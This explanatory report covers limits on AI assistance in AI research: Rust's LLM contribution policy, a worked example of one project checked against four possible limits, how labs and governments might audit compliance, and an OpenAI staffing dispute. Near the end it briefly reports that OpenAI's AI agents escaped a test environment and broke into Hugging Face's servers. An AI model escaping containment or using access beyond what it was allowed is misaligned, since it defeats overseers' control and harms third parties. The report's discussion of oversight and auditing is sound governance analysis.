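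Another difference is that labs use AI in nearly all their work. ICML's hidden phrases were useful because nobody following the ban would have had an LLM write their review. In a lab where AI writes over 90% of the code, evidence that AI worked on a project does almost nothing to show that someone broke a rule. Inspectors would have to look at what the AI did and whether the project counted as AI research, which can be unclear. For instance, an engineer might have AI speed up the company's billing database, and the team that trains new models might later use the same code.

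Much more openness would make these disputes easier to settle. The AI Futures Project proposes that an agreement with China include "total research transparency", which would let outsiders see almost everything that a company's own researchers can see. The METR employee thinks this would make checking compliance almost trivial. Rules wouldn't have to cover every edge case, because competitors' researchers could object when a company broke the spirit of a rule. But the companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The METR employee therefore expects a more limited system of outside auditing.

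### Rust's rules for AI-written code

The open-source project that develops the programming language Rust, and accepts code from the public, may be the closest existing case to a limit on AI contributions in a lab. In August 2026, *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) announced rules for Rust's main code repository. The repository had 1,281 proposed changes waiting, and reviewers could no longer assume that someone who submitted polished code had worked hard on it or understood it.

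The Rust project's *LLM Usage Policy* allows contributors to use LLMs to answer questions, check, suggest and review, "But not to create." In practice, the main rules are:

- Contributors may use an LLM however they like, without disclosing it, if nobody else sees the output.
- They may not post comments, documentation or error messages that an LLM created, apart from trivial changes and clearly marked quotations.
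- They may submit code that an LLM created, as an experiment, if they disclose this and a reviewer has agreed in advance. The code must be well tested and very unlikely to undermine Rust's safety guarantees, and both people must commit to understanding it fully.
- If more than half of the changes accepted in a six-week period are LLM-created, Rust stops accepting new ones for at least ten days and until the share falls below half.

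Under the policy, text that an LLM wrote first counts as LLM-created, no matter how much a person edits it. David, who had an LLM turn his bullet points into prose, couldn't post the result as documentation. What Elif did would be allowed, because the policy explicitly lets contributors have an LLM generate solutions, learn from them and then write their own.

Rust's 50% rule caps AI's share of the work, which none of the main proposals for labs would do. The rule relies on contributors to disclose honestly which changes an LLM created. Suppose Rust accepts 400 changes in six weeks, and contributors disclose 190 of them (47.5%) as LLM-created. Rust would not have to pause. But if another 20 were LLM-created and undisclosed, the true share would be 52.5%, and Rust should have paused.

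Agreement was difficult because Rust has no leader who can impose a policy. Five teams had to approve this one, and Nelson called the need for 30 people's approval a "nightmare". Some members think AI does so much damage to society and the climate that nobody should use it. Others strongly disagree, including TC, a member of the language team, who told the Rust project that the best models were now "too good to ignore". The proposal, *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (2026), kept the discussion manageable by barring comments on AI's environmental impact, its long-term social and economic effects, copyright, and the morality of people who use it.

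The resulting policy takes no official position on whether LLMs are good and doesn't bind teams that haven't ratified it, such as the language team. Nelson doesn't think every rule in it is wholly good. IFP's if-then plan for labs is similarly meant to let people agree on a rule without first agreeing about AI.

The Rust project admits that it can't enforce many of the policy's clauses. It wants to remove "plausible deniability", so that people have to either follow the policy or knowingly break it. The form for proposing a change includes a question about whether the proposer used an LLM. Under the project's *Reviewing with LLMs*, a reviewer may close the proposal if the proposer deleted the question without answering. Reviewers may also close proposals that are obviously LLM-created but undisclosed, for example when the description doesn't match the code, but they don't have to look for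 them. Only lying about LLM use carries a formal penalty, which is a warning at first and possibly a ban for repeat offenders.

Contributors soon raised hard cases in the discussion thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*. One has a repetitive strain injury in both wrists and uses AI autocompletion to save keystrokes, even when they know what they want to write. The policy would probably treat most of this use as trivial but still require disclosure, which another participant thought excessive. A contributor with more than 100 past submissions complained that the policy treats AI-assisted work as inferior regardless of its merits.

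Other software projects have faced the same choice. Clippy's *LLM Usage* applies Rust's policy to Clippy, a tool that checks Rust code for common mistakes. LLVM, which makes compiler components, bans AI agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. LLVM's rule is closer than Rust's to the 2024 red line, which also depends on approval.

A lab couldn't simply copy Rust's policy. Rust doesn't restrict private use of AI because it mainly wants to protect its reviewers and its members' understanding of the code. A government that wanted to slow automated AI research might most need to regulate private conversations in which AI suggests new training methods. But asking people directly, as Rust does, could work better in a lab, because the lab could use its logs to catch false answers.

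### One project under four limits

Suppose Ivan, a researcher at a frontier lab, asks the lab's newest model how to train models more cheaply. The model suggests twelve ideas, and Ivan picks the seventh, which is to skip text that the model being trained already predicts well. The newest model then writes the code, runs 40 tests and drafts the report. Ivan approves each test and the final report.

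| Limit | Did Ivan's project comply? | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI may lead at most a quarter of projects | Depends on the lab's other projects, and on whether AI led this one | Usage logs for every project, with a fixed rule for deciding who led |
| People must come up with the research ideas | No, unless Ivan already had the idea | The first conversation, and Ivan's earlier notes |
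| A person must approve the work and understand it | Ivan approved it, but may not understand it | Approval times, and an interview with Ivan |
| Only models at least nine months old may assist AI research | No | The model's version in the usage log, and the date it finished training |

The logs would show that AI wrote all the code, but they wouldn't settle whether it led the project. Ivan chose the goal and picked the idea, while the model did nearly everything else. Anthropic's 26% figure depends on many judgements like this one, so a lab close to its cap would have a reason to make them in its own favour.

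It would be easier to find out where the idea came from. If Ivan described it in his notes in March and asked the model in August, the model only repeated something he already knew. Ivan could fake a note on his own laptop, but a dated record on the lab's servers would be harder for him to change. The lab could still change that record, so an outside inspector might want a copy that the lab can't edit.

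Approval is easy to record, but also easy to give carelessly. If Ivan approved the 40 tests in four minutes, he spent an average of six seconds on each. If an inspector then asked him why the method skips some text and what might go wrong as a result, he might do no better than Farah, who couldn't explain her agent's choice of statistical method.

The nine-month rule is the clearest to apply here, because training efficiency is obviously AI research. But the lab might take a model that finished training a year ago and train it further on recent research, so the rule would have to specify whether the nine months then start again. And if Ivan had used an old enough model, the rule would have allowed AI to do the same share of the work.

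### Three kinds of enforcement

A lab is in the strongest position to enforce limits on its own staff because it has the logs and can dismiss people. But nobody inside can easily stop its leaders from dropping a limit or sidelining the people who enforce it. OpenAI split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in August 2026. It had dissolved two earlier safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

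A government that limits labs needs a way in. The AI Futures Project lists several levels of access for auditors:

- public information only
- answers to high-level questions, and results of tests that the company runs
- the same access to company systems as an employee
- a place inside the company, working alongside its staff
- direct checks on computing power, for example with devices that monitor network traffic

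The auditors could be government officials, certified independent organisations or representatives of competing companies. Competitors know what to look for and have a strong motive to find it, though they might learn secrets or make unfair accusations. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce limits on computing power if the penalties were harsh, but it would still prefer auditors with extensive access.

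Limits that states impose on each other are harder to enforce, because a government might help its own labs cheat by tampering with monitoring equipment or hiding data centres. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues base enforcement mainly on chips, since frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Intelligence agencies would help find the chips by tracking supply chains and electricity use. Even training runs below the treaty's cap would need approval and monitoring if they used more than 10^22 operations.

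The treaty's ban on certain research would be much harder to check than its limits on chips, because a few people can develop an idea without a large data centre. Scher and colleagues would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. Journals and universities have no close equivalent of this problem, so their experience is least useful here. It is probably most useful for a lab limiting its own staff, because the lab, like a journal or university, would be one organisation judging what individuals did.

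### Who could look inside a lab?

US states have started to require some outside scrutiny. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have similar frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further and become the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

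These duties don't limit AI assistance, but they could help enforce a limit. Several labs include thresholds for automated AI research in their frameworks, and an auditor could ask for the evidence behind a lab's claim to be below its threshold. Incident reports are less likely to help, since a lab could break such a limit without anything that looks like an accident. The penalties are also modest. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

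Auditors and regulators would also depend on employees willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how this can go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that several of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

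OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers. It didn't disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

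The researchers gave a very different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had been given this access for recruiting and had later asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

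Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The three also denied leaking information about less monitorable models to the press.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it was enforcing confidentiality that labs need before they can safely let auditors in. If the researchers' account is accurate, OpenAI punished people for ordinary contact with an evaluator it had invited. Whistleblower protection may not cover such contact, because the employee may be answering routine questions rather than reporting wrongdoing.

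Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that its remaining employees were now "guessing where the line is". They asked the company to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear written rules would help whichever account is right, because OpenAI could protect its secrets without leaving employees afraid to answer an inspector's questions.
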